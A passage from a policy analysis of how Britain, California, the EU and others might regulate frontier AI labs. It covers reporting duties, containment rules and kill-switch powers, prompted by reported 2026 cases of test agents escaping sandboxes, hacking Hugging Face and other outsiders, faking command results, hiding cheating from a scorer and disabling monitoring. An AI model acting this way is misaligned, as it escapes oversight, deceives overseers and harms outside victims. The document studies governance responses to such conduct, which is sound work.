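| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall | None: no developer was publishing weights |
| Liability and redress | Clearer responsibility and better routes to compensation | Relevant only after the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protected channels for staff to raise concerns | Possibly relevant: some OpenAI staff knew of the earlier escapes |

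Public discussion of AI safety focuses mostly on rules about release, but these would have helped least in July. The companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but even if they all kept that promise, an accident could still happen during a test. The committee also found the promise flawed because companies have different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own models meet them.

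The last row is more speculative. Former employees told MPs about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. But the OpenAI staff who looked into the agents' behaviour in June saw no need to stop the run, and nobody has said that an employee wanted to warn an outside body and felt unable to.

#### A separate regulator

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI. AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The separation would avoid the kind of conflict of interest that Callaghan found at Pirbright.

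A practical difficulty with the arrangement is finding enough experts for both bodies. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), and the committee itself warns that AISI's access to talent needs protection. A regulator with few experts of its own would depend heavily on AISI's advice, which would be awkward whenever it had to inspect AISI.

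#### Internal deployment, training and containment

The fourth gap the committee identifies covers the period before a model's release. The committee wants "enforceable containment" and controls on training, testing and "internal deployment", which means a company using a model for its own staff, whether or not it ever sells the model. The regulator it proposes could pause high-risk training and testing, and the new safeguards would apply throughout development.

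Containment rules can be enforced only if someone outside the company can check containment and act when it fails. In July, OpenAI already had a sandbox, monitoring tools and staff on call, so a rule requiring only these would have changed little. A more useful rule would have required OpenAI to put someone in charge of everything the sandbox depended on, including Artifactory, and to watch the hacking tests as they ran. It could also have required OpenAI to keep the tests suspended after an escape until it understood how the agents had got out. OpenAI did not yet understand this when it restarted the tests on 7 July.

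The committee also proposes a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. Switching off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers was a material change in safeguards, so the proposal could apply to a test of a model that had already passed its release assessment. But laboratories routinely switch off safeguards for tests, so a regulator would probably have to assess each type of test rather than each run.

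The proposed duties apply to developers of "designated" high-risk systems, but a regulator cannot designate a prototype it does not know about. The law would need either to make companies declare such models or to cover every model above some threshold. That threshold would need to be set carefully, because Sol had only a High rating for hacking and the prototype was not significantly larger than Sol.

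A law aimed only at developers would also miss some of the organisations involved in testing. AISI did not develop Mythos 5, and Irregular, which built the environment for Anthropic's hacking tests, did not develop Claude. A duty on anyone who runs a hacking test with the usual safeguards off would cover both, though the bill would need a further clause to bind AISI, because an Act does not normally bind government departments unless it makes clear that it does.

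### What the government has offered

On 12 October, five weeks before the committee reported, Narayan told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. He announced three measures: more use of advanced AI in government cyber defences, a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving agents, and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. These measures would help potential victims or deal with incidents already under way.

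In a speech the same day he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. That would not have affected a test either. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told Woollacott that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

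The government has been more definite about money, promising AISI an extra £120 million. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget put £500 million behind wider measures, including testing advanced AI, using AI in cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. With more money, AISI can test more models more thoroughly, but only those that companies choose to show it.

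#### The letter from AISI

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November. AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, when Burnham read parts of it to MPs. The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They told Burnham that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. They did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

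The passages that LBC quotes strengthen the case for rules on internal deployment, although they contain no request for new legal powers. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, so a regulator whose powers began at release might learn of it only after the laboratory had built and replaced several generations of models.

#### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. He called for an international agreement with four "guardrails":

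- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

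OpenAI's July tests did not meet the first guardrail, because nobody stepped in for days, or the third, because no outsider had checked the sandbox. The guardrails therefore cover the right problems, but they are still only aims. Until the summit, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment commits the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. He did not propose a bill on AI laboratories.

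A few days later Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, suggested that developers must allow independent testing of their models. The BBC asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whether the government could change the law to require this. He replied that Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He thought people who wanted a law were perhaps looking for something "emotionally satisfying".

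### Most of the laboratories are abroad

Reynolds argued that because the most advanced development happens in the United States, with China some way behind, no single country could legislate for it. Byrne's committee accepts the premise, describing most developers of the most advanced models as outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach".

The objection is largely right about inspections. A British inspector could not enter OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and ask to see the settings on Artifactory. Among the organisations whose agents attacked outsiders in July, only AISI, a part of the British government, was plainly within reach of British law. That is a reason to start with AISI. Parliament could set rules for hacking tests in Britain without any foreign company's cooperation, and those rules would also cover work that Google DeepMind does at its London headquarters.

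Britain could also regulate foreign companies that do business in the country, as Australia intends to do. On 10 November the Australian government announced compulsory safety and security requirements for advanced AI companies operating there, to be enforced by a new regulator (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. An Australian parliamentary committee has since recommended placing evaluators inside laboratories with access like an employee's. It suggests that laboratories training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. AISI could do that work for Britain.

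The most useful rules for Britain may be California's, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in that state. On the day of Byrne's report, the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to draw up containment plans and have them verified, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Unlike Burnham's proposals, the recommendations would cover internal tests, where most of July's agents were running. If California adopts them, Britain could ask American companies for the test results instead of carrying out its own inspections.

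Conditions on doing business would do much less to restrain a developer that has no British office or customers and publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. Byrne's committee is particularly concerned about Chinese models of this kind. It wants international agreement as well as domestic law, and warns that international negotiations must not delay UK legislation.

### Losing access to models

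Reynolds also argues that compulsion could lead Britain to lose access to AI models. If a company stopped cooperating with AISI, which tests models, often before release, Britain would know less about the dangers. British businesses and public bodies would lose models they need for their work if the company left the British market altogether, and the economic cost could be much larger.

AISI depends on goodwill for access to AI models, so a new law could put that access at risk, but Britain has already lost access without passing one. During 2026 the White House barred Britain from the latest models of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The ban ended after Narayan lobbied against it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve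 sovereign AI capabilities* had warned that partners could cut Britain off "at whim".

That episode shows that voluntary arrangements are less secure than Reynolds implies, but a law could also be risky. An American government willing to restrict exports for its own reasons might well object to a British regulator demanding access to American companies' secrets. Britain would run less risk if it acted with Australia and others, because a company is less likely to abandon several markets than one.

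The risk also depends on what the law requires. A duty to hand over an unreleased model is much more intrusive than a duty to show that an independent evaluator has checked the sandbox. Parliament could begin with the second duty, which July's incidents suggest is also more urgent.

### Deterring investment

British ministers have long worried that strict rules would drive AI companies abroad. The peer who spoke in June said that Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe, where regulation had damaged innovation.

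Byrne's committee replies that safeguards would help growth, because people and businesses will not adopt AI that they don't trust. It uses OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. Using the top of that range, the committee calculates as much as £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom of the range would give about £12 billion a year by the same method.

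These figures estimate what AI could add and do not isolate the effect of regulation. The committee may be right that trust matters, especially for small firms, but these estimates are not evidence of that. They also give little support to the argument that regulation would reduce the gain. Most of the gain would come from British organisations using AI, much of it developed abroad, so rules for a handful of laboratories would threaten it mainly by causing those companies to withhold their products, which makes the investment objection a form of the access objection.

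The remaining risk is that a laboratory might put its next research office in another country. Rules limited to the most capable models would spare nearly all British start-ups. The largest companies could afford to comply, and TechRadar warns that costly testing requirements could protect them from smaller competitors. The location of a research office matters less if California and Australia adopt similar rules. The committee also sees a commercial opportunity in selling other countries Britain's expertise in testing AI.

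### Laboratories that reform themselves

Since July, OpenAI has cut the live internet connection for its most advanced training, and Anthropic has done the same for its internal evaluations. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says its strongest models continually test the containment. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

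These reforms cover much of what the committee means by controls on internal deployment and containment, and the companies made them faster than Parliament could have passed an Act. Cutting the live connection addresses the most obvious weakness in the July tests. The new reviews might have made less difference, because a hacking test can take place while a model is still in research, before the first review.

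One argument for a law is that companies can reverse voluntary changes when a competitor gets ahead or a deadline approaches. Another is that companies may not get the changes right on their own. OpenAI's August reforms did not stop a research model from reaching the internet in September. Its latest measures may be better, but outsiders need a way to check.

A law could require AI companies to submit their safety cases to a regulator for acceptance, as oil companies must before they can operate a platform in British waters. AI companies judge their own safety cases. These may be argued just as carefully, but the people who decide whether they are good enough work for the company that wants to proceed.

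TechRadar reports that OpenAI has called for compulsory national safety rules, with independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that include risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. Both companies may benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and Byrne described the companies at his hearing as in "disarray" over what the rules should be. Even so, ministers who cite the laboratories' reforms as a reason not to legislate have more confidence in self-regulation than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

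## Duties to report incidents and near misses

Most of the 2026 incidents became public through voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face announced the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI later published their own accounts. Journalists found at least one more. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents in September to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

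One disclosure can lead to others. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told a California hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to run the search that uncovered its own break-ins, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

No law in force in July required AI developers to tell the public when a model escaped, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. California does require companies to disclose when hackers steal their data. KQED warned against treating other developers' silence as strong evidence that they had had no similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one of its own soon afterwards.

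### California's threshold

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's law is the natural place to start. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used only inside the company. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

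Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Tampering with weights.** Somebody accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
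- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody was hurt in July, and nothing suggests damage approaching a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. The law excludes tests designed to draw out deception of the developer. KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

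The agents did aim to hide their cheating from the scorer, and some of them faked the results of commands. Lawyers could dispute whether a scoring program is part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring" and whether the faking showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke sixteen days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of the faking, so the strongest argument for a report was not yet public.

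Legislators set the high threshold deliberately. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July attack.

OpenAI opposed the earlier bill, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants a duty to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack but would be hard to apply to the false murder tip, in which Claude used a public form and took nothing.

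### What earlier reports could have changed

Even if the attack had met California's reporting threshold, a report would have given the state little information that wasn't already in the news. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Its report would not have been due until 4 August.

Reports of the earlier warnings would have been more useful. In a September order, California governor Gavin Newsom asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November a panel of experts recommended widening the range of reportable incidents and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

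The table applies both deadlines to what OpenAI's staff found, as if the law had made each finding reportable. The agents first took data from Hugging Face on 11 July.

| What staff found | Date | Due within 15 days | Due within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had reached the internet | About 26 May | 10 June | 28 May |
| An agent was scanning the research network | 27 June | 12 July | 29 June |
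| Agents had taken control of Artifactory | 5 July | 20 July | 7 July |
| The agents had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 22 July |

The shorter deadline matters most for the June and July findings. With 15 days to file, OpenAI could have reported both after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. A 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the state about Artifactory by the day it restarted the tests.

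People don't report a warning they haven't recognised. The staff on call in June thought the run could safely continue, so a duty to report anything "serious" would probably have failed at that point. A rule could instead name particular events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that is supposed to be offline. Staff can recognise such an event without judging how dangerous it is.

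### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets out the details for companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a company must first report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must explain the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. If the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI's first report was due between 22 July and 4 August.

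OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That doesn't prove the attack met the European threshold, because a company can also report as a precaution. It is also unclear whether the rules cover the prototype, given Kwon and Casper's doubts about internal use.

The compulsory updates are an advantage of the European system, because first accounts are often wrong. Guru told the August hearing that Anthropic's models had believed they were still in an exercise, a view the company withdrew a month later. Guru also said that the incident had affected no customer data, perhaps meaning the data of Anthropic's own customers, since Claude had copied user data in bulk from one of the victims. California allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to.

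The quality of reports will depend on how well companies have prepared. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about one at any of the five companies.

### From reports to investigations

On 18 September, the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Kara finds that reporting rules in the EU and the American states don't reliably bring incidents to light, ensure independent investigations, or pass the lessons to other developers. The table sets the brief's seven recommendations beside the July attack.

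| What GovAI recommends | How it applies to July |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI staff knew of agents reaching the internet from late May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The attack came from an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders investigated with OpenAI's consent and on agreed terms |
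| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents they were |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could not question the prototype, because OpenAI had cut off access to it |
| Test "safe harbours", legal protection for early and candid reports | California later sued OpenAI, citing some of the company's own disclosures |
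| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons | Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting |

The clearest reason for independent investigation is that nobody outside OpenAI has been allowed to examine certain matters, including the quality of its safeguards and its response. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories that they want to keep working with, according to CalMatters.

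Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want the United States to create a federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The Board can compel people to provide evidence, and aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes the limits they propose for the new agency. The agency could investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, each investigation would have to keep to its incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

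An agency like this could have asked why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. It would also have had more than six days to read the transcripts. But it would need staff who could understand them, or AI tools that did not come from the company under investigation.

Sharing lessons may be the easiest improvement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies use this agreement. If OpenAI had warned the others in May that agents were escaping its sandboxes, Anthropic might have checked its own tests two months sooner.

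### Washington's voluntary system

The US federal government began to ask for reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed the 20 visa applications. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process. A day later, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA issued joint guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents.

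The guidance recommends keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting a system. OpenAI's restart in July would have fallen short on the last two, since the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand the message board. However, the guidance is voluntary. The task force used the word "must", but Michael's process did not yet exist, and Hoefer mentions no penalty for a company that fails to report.

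### What counts as a near miss

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that AI incidents had no agreed definition in July 2025. It defines them by their effects, as harm events, which caused real-world harm, or near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

The American guidance is based on the operator's controls instead. As Hoefer explains, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or human oversight of it. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page.

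These definitions can conflict. In June, OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to enter other parts of the company's network but harmed no one outside it. Judged by its effects, this was a near miss. Under the American definition it looks like a full control incident, which seems the better description because the agents broke through their containment.

The American definition is harder to apply to AISI's case, because AISI had set its agents so few explicit limits online that it is debatable which ones they broke. An operator that sets fewer limits will have fewer control incidents to report. Defining incidents by their effects avoids this problem but risks covering too much, because almost anything an agent does online could cause harm in some circumstances.

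A broad definition could also produce more reports than any agency could read. When Anthropic searched its records after the summer, it found possible signs of internet access in 9.2 million transcripts, but only four cases turned out to be serious break-ins. A company worried about penalties might report far too many cases, just to be safe.

California's law already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Minor near misses could go into a similar summary, with counts and a few examples, and only the named events would need a report within 48 hours. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine cases from other safety-critical industries, also considers voluntary channels alongside compulsory thresholds.

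### Candour and lawsuits

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want the same information.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified.

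Lawyers at other laboratories may conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so withholding information is legally risky too, at least for a company whose secrets are likely to become public.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour to protect companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. The safe harbour has to be narrow, because if reporting an attack also protected the company from claims over the attack itself, Hugging Face would lose any chance of compensation. The law could stop a regulator from using a report made promptly as evidence against the company, but still let victims sue over the attack.

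Reports can also help attackers, as a full description of the zero-day in Artifactory would have done if hackers had read it before a fix was available. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and officials must consider security before they pass one on. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a state portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Complete secrecy would prevent other laboratories from learning from an incident, so a regulator would need to publish the lessons once the flaw was fixed.

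### Britain

No British AI law requires a laboratory to report an escape. The 24-hour reporting deadline in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill applies to organisations that an escaped agent might attack. Data protection law can require an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, but that duty would also normally fall on the victim. AISI voluntarily published an account of its own incident a week after stopping the tests.

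In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether he thought they were adequate. She requested an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. In October the government proposed its amendment on understanding AI-related cyber incidents. In November Byrne's committee went further and recommended compulsory reporting that includes near misses.

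In 2024 Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed that DSIT build the capacity to monitor and investigate AI incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. The database would cover the most urgent gap first and could eventually collect reports from every British regulator. There is a precedent in pathogen laboratories, where employers already have to report dangerous occurrences as well as accidents.

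A British reporting duty would have to apply to whoever runs a test, or it would not cover AISI. The reports should also go to a body other than AISI, which would otherwise receive reports about itself.

Getting reports from foreign laboratories is harder. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Britain cannot count on California to pass them on, because SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

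Parliament could require companies that do business in Britain to send a British regulator a copy of any incident report they file in California or Brussels. This would add little work, as they would already have written the report. But the gaps in those rules would then affect Britain too. California's current threshold would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, so Britain would have had to rely on a copy of whatever OpenAI sent to the EU authorities.

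## Powers to stop a test or switch off a model

If OpenAI had told a regulator in May that its agents were getting onto the internet, that would have achieved little unless the regulator could also stop the tests. No British regulator has that power over an AI laboratory. In September a peer proposed an emergency power to shut AI systems down, which the press called a "kill switch", and the government rejected it.

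People use "kill switch" for at least four different powers:

| Power | Who could use it | How fast | Which leak it could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a test or training run | The laboratory, or a regulator with authority over it | Under a minute at OpenAI, once somebody gives the order | Agents acting outside while the weights stay in the laboratory |
| Suspend a service | The company, or a regulator where it does business | Fast for the company, slower if a regulator has to order it | One involving a model that is already in public use |
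| Cut off access in one country | That country's government, or the supplier's | Probably hours or days, since many organisations have to act | None at its source, though it protects people who rely on the model |
| Recall a copied model | Nobody, reliably | Possibly never | Weights that have left the laboratory |

Only the power to halt a test would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a prototype with no public service to suspend, and cutting off British access to ChatGPT would not have affected them.

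### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop its models' output on a job within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent acts by producing text, such as a command to run, so without output it can't take another step. But programs it has already started on other people's computers may keep running.

In July this speed would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because the attack on it was over before the alert. About 281½ hours passed between the agents regaining internet access on 8 July and staff starting to stop the runs on 19 July, and nearly 276 of those hours came before the alert. Stopping the runs as soon as the alert came would have shortened the episode by 2%, though it might have protected some of OpenAI's own secrets.

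OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, in which case the same halt could have prevented the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had always closely monitored its "highest risk workloads", though these evidently did not include a hacking test with the filters off.

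Requiring staff to justify continuing a run, rather than stopping it, may matter more than the 35 seconds. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, a process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The rule would probably have stopped the run that staff let continue on 27 June, unless they had recorded the alert as false because they thought the agent's network scanning was harmless. In September OpenAI told members of Congress that it was working towards shutdowns that need no human decision in cases of severe misalignment, Goryachev reports.

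OpenAI has also shown that a leading laboratory can stop for a while. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and said its largest planned run of that kind would stay on hold while it did smaller tests. It paused again in September. But the company made these decisions itself, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is also voluntary. EU law does now require the leading developers to have a policy of this sort.

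### The proposal in Parliament

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled his amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in early September. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he also wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres, and that he called the new powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system that threatened critical infrastructure.

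The debate was about dangers much worse than a stolen dataset. In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel had already proposed a similar power in the Commons, with the support of eleven other MPs, among them two Conservatives. The campaign group ControlAI backed the efforts in both Houses, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The Commons clause, which Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, set out in full, would let regulations give a minister the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

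- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important network.
- An AI system caused this or contributed to it, whether or not a person was directing the system.
- The result is a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves to enforce the rules, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

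Sobel's clause would probably not have applied to the July tests even if OpenAI had run them in London. It covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and the prototype was available to neither. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but not in the version OpenAI was testing, so lawyers could dispute whether the clause covered it. The theft of credentials and code from Hugging Face also fell far short of a catastrophic risk. The clause is better suited to a disaster involving AI already in wide use, including a deliberate attack.

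Its most practical parts are about preparation. Data centres would need equipment to carry out a shutdown order, a secure line to the minister and regular exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent it happening again. OpenAI did not do enough of this before it restarted its tests in July.

### The government's reasons

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said, adding that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and cited AISI's research and the Bill's other measures.

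The government's objection is right about laboratories abroad, since an agent running on a computer in America could attack a British hospital even if nobody in Britain had access to the model. But the proposal also covered data centres, and a minister can have a data centre in Britain switched off. That power would be worth having if, for example, somebody were running a dangerous AI service from a British site. Its limited reach is a weak reason to reject it.

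Ministers were open to some powers of this kind. A week before the rejection, UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) included government amendments on "vendor-related directions". These would let a minister order an organisation that carries out essential activities to stop using or remove a supplier's goods or services if their use could threaten national security. The supplier could be based anywhere. The amendments don't mention AI, but their wording is broad enough to cover an AI service. On the same day, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

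Suppose a British electricity company used an American AI model to manage its network, and the model began changing settings without permission. The minister could order the company to disconnect the model. The minister would normally consult the company and the supplier first, though national security could justify skipping this. The order would have to allow reasonable time for any work involved. If the company were not yet subject to such orders, ministers could make it subject to them immediately under an urgent procedure. That change would lapse after 28 days (not counting longer parliamentary breaks) unless both Houses approved it.

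Such an order would protect the electricity company from a product it had chosen to use. It would be useless against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had no service to disconnect.

Other countries can also cut Britain off, as the White House did for a time in 2026. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal but told ITPro that dependence on American technology already gives foreign powers "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. He has a commercial interest in saying this, since he wants the government to buy from British suppliers. Still, an order to stop using a foreign model will be easier to give if the electricity company has another way to run its network.

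According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government went further in October with a new clause in the Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. This seems to be the amendment that Telecompaper describes more modestly, as a way to understand AI-related incidents and prevent repeats. Smith fears that such powers will delay British access to new models, and cites GovAI research which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Neither account mentions a power to halt a test, though inspections might reveal that a test needed halting.

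### Regulators who could act before a catastrophe

Byrne's committee wants a regulator that can intervene much earlier than Sobel's clause would allow. According to SCL, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control. It would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely. In late May, when agents had reached the internet but had not yet attacked Hugging Face, a regulator with these powers could have ordered a laboratory in Britain to stop testing and repair its sandbox. Inspectors of animal pathogen laboratories already have a similar power.

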